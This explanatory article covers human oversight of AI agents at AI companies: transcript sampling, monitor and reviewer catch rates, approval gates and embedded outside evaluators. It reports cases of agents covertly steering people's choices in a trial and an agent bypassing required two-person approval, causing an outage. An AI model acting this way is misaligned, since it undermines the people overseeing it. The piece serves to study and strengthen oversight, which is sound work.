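These rates don't prove that real authority has moved from people to AI, though they sound alarming. They count only dedicated safety reviews, so they leave out engineers who read an agent's code before using it. They also fall as the number of agents grows. If Anthropic doubled its agents and its staff still read 50 transcripts, the rate would halve even if people kept the same control over important decisions. Anthropic has also publicly disclosed its handover of routine monitoring.

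A random sample can be sound even if it is a tiny fraction of all the transcripts, because what people can learn from it depends on how many they read and hardly at all on how many exist.

| How common a serious problem is | Chance that 50 random transcripts include one | Chance that 3,000 do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99.5% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 39% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 95% |
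| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.005% | 0.3% |

A company that read fifty random transcripts would find out within a week if its agents were misbehaving a tenth of the time. It would almost never find a rare problem this way. With agents taking 50 to 100 million actions a week, a disastrous act that occurs once in a million actions would happen 50 to 100 times a week.

The 50 cases that people read at Anthropic are the ones its automated review ranks highest, which is a sensible way to look for rare problems if the ranking is good. But these readers work from AI summaries and learn almost nothing about what the monitors passed as harmless. Because AI selects their evidence, the company would also need to have them read a random sample of unflagged transcripts.

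A company could test monitoring, ranking and human review together by planting flaws in its agents' work. Suppose it plants 100. The monitors flag 90, the ranking puts 45 of those in front of people, and people recognise 36. A report on the monitors alone would give a catch rate of 90 per cent, although people caught only 36 per cent. The company should count the other 54 flagged flaws as caught only if an automated step stopped them.

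Apollo has run tests of this kind on monitors at both companies, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the human reviewers who come after the monitors. Anthropic acknowledges it has not extensively evaluated its human review, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work. So outsiders can't tell how much protection reading those 50 transcripts provides.

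Oversight also depends on how quickly people respond. In an incident OpenAI disclosed in September, its monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people read 50 a week, clearing them would take almost two years. Staff would presumably work faster in an emergency, but nobody has shown how much faster.

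### Who sets the direction?

Both companies say that people still set the research priorities and make the consequential go or no-go decisions. Pistillo and colleagues report that these decisions belong to senior staff such as chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has outlined a future in which AI makes research far more efficient while people still control its direction. Anthropic sees itself on that path.

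The position is plausible, but companies have a strong reason to move away from it. Anthropic reports that Claude sessions spend about 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input. At that rate, Claude works for two hours of a ten-hour session. Making it twice as fast would save one hour, while removing the wait would save eight. Some of the waiting may be time when people are asleep or busy elsewhere, so the figure doesn't measure how long they spend thinking. Still, as agents get faster, each remaining human step takes up a larger share of the total time.

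Agents can also influence decisions that people still have the right to make. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic trial in which each person's AI agent was secretly assigned an option to favour, and people chose that option 86 per cent of the time. The agents' influence depends on what people would have chosen alone. If half would have picked the favoured option anyway, at least 36 of the other 50 in every 100 must have switched, or 72 per cent. If 80 per cent would have picked it anyway, the minimum number who switched falls to 6 in every 100.

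A research director is in a similar position if agents write all the proposals she chooses between. She could test this by listing the experiments she would fund before she reads the proposals. If her final choices differ more from her list each year, she should be able to say what evidence changed her mind.

### Approval where work becomes permanent

A company can keep people in the workflow without having them read everything by requiring their approval only where an agent's work becomes permanent. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a woman with no formal training in software engineering who used coding agents to build a healthcare practice's software. One agent wrote the code, and another reviewed it without seeing the first agent's conversation. She then tried the change on a private copy of the platform, and it went live only if she approved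 it. She also decided which lessons the agents carried into later sessions. The agents had no access to live data.

This worked well for things she could see, such as whether a page behaved as she intended, but less well where she relied on automated checks. Some monitors confirmed that the steps in a backup had run, but not that they had produced a usable backup. One report calculated its pass rate only from checks that returned a result, so if 10 of 100 checks silently stopped running and 88 of the other 90 passed, it would show 98 per cent. In the worst incident, a monitor misclassified legitimate work as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the platform. She learned to recreate a failure on purpose and confirm that the test detected it before she trusted the test.

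The study covers one person and one platform, and Ferris and Bonilla don't claim that her method reduced defects. AI research may also be harder to supervise this way, because a hidden flaw in a new model, like a bad backup, is harder to notice than a broken page. The agents that reviewed the code came from the same model family as the one that wrote it, so they may have shared its blind spots.

At an AI company, work becomes permanent when somebody merges code into the main codebase, adds data to a training set or changes the rules of a monitor. Claude writes more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's merged code, and The Decoder reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck there. If people had to approve every merge, they would soon be approving changes without reading them. It makes more sense to reserve human approval for changes to training data, safety tests and monitoring,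 and to let automated tests and random checks cover the rest.

Approval also fails if the agent can act without it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classifies 695 publicly reported incidents. In one, an Amazon agent assigned to fix a bug had inherited an engineer's access rights and made a change without the required approval from two people. The change took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. A company therefore has to enforce approval through the agent's permissions as well as its instructions. Because the paper covers reported failures, it can't show how often approval works.

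### Decisions reserved for named people

The other kind of safeguard is outside the workflow. Pistillo and colleagues propose that each company publish a list of decisions that only people may authorise, such as starting a large training run, deploying a model or weakening the oversight of agents. The company would also disclose any case in which an agent made such a decision. Anthropic said in a November filing for its share offering that it was considering human review and approval of "certain decisions", but it has not yet specified them.

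A list protects formal authority, but to have real authority, the person who decides also needs some evidence that agents haven't selected. At these companies, agents also help to build the safety tests and summarise the results. Before a launch, the chief scientist could follow a human-first procedure, starting from a random set of raw test results. That takes too long for every code change, but it is practical for a few decisions a year.

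Pistillo and colleagues would also plant flawed proposals and count how many the decision-makers reject. With so few decisions, their estimate of the rejection rate would be imprecise. If executives caught all three proposals planted in a year, they could still miss more than half in the long run. Practice exercises would provide more cases.

### What the companies have done about outside evaluators

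Embedded evaluators work inside a company but report independently. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring them in and give them access comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this. Later that month both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

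Anthropic first named the consultancy Accenture as an embedded evaluator, and will pay it directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. On 15 October, Anthropic announced a stronger arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff now have offices and computers at Anthropic.

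OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator thezvi welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's promise.

| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams | Selected models, data, records and staff for each agreed task |
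| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No access to Slack, and limits on whom they can talk to |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Mainly the behaviour of models and the tests and monitors meant to catch problems |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions | Terms vary; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information from Apollo |

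METR can say publicly whether it thinks Anthropic's redactions were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions, but it can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Transluce has six weeks and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo's Handoff report recommends more outside assessment, and Apollo has its own interest in that growth because it will have six people at OpenAI for four months.

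Employees also have to feel safe talking to evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three staff in October for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, colleagues may now hesitate to answer evaluators' questions.

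Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* notes that the company calls the comparison imperfect. Unlike banks, which can't choose their regulators, AI companies choose their evaluators and set the terms. Access can also shrink during an assessment. In November METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which Pistillo and colleagues call the most extensive independent assessment so far. They report that redactions removed most of the decisive evidence, and that a planned check on how much computing power went to safety was dropped midway.

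Evaluators can give the public and the company's staff an account that is independent of the people who want to launch, though they can't stop a training run or a launch. A person who approves decisions inside the workflow can prevent a particular mistake, but shares the agents' information and the company's deadlines. Evaluators work too slowly to catch most individual mistakes, but they can find out whether the approval process works.

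METR's terms at Anthropic seem broad enough for that, since they cover the company's practices. Its team could ask for the notes an executive made before she saw the agents' recommendation. It could also read a random sample of transcripts, which the company's own review lacks. If each of the six people read 20 every working day, they would read about 2,400 in four weeks. They would then have a 91 per cent chance of reading at least one transcript with a problem that affects one in 1,000, though they would still have to recognise it. According to thezvi, none of OpenAI's four agreements covers whether the company follows its own safety practices, so its assessors may learn a good deal about its models without learning who decides in practice to release them.
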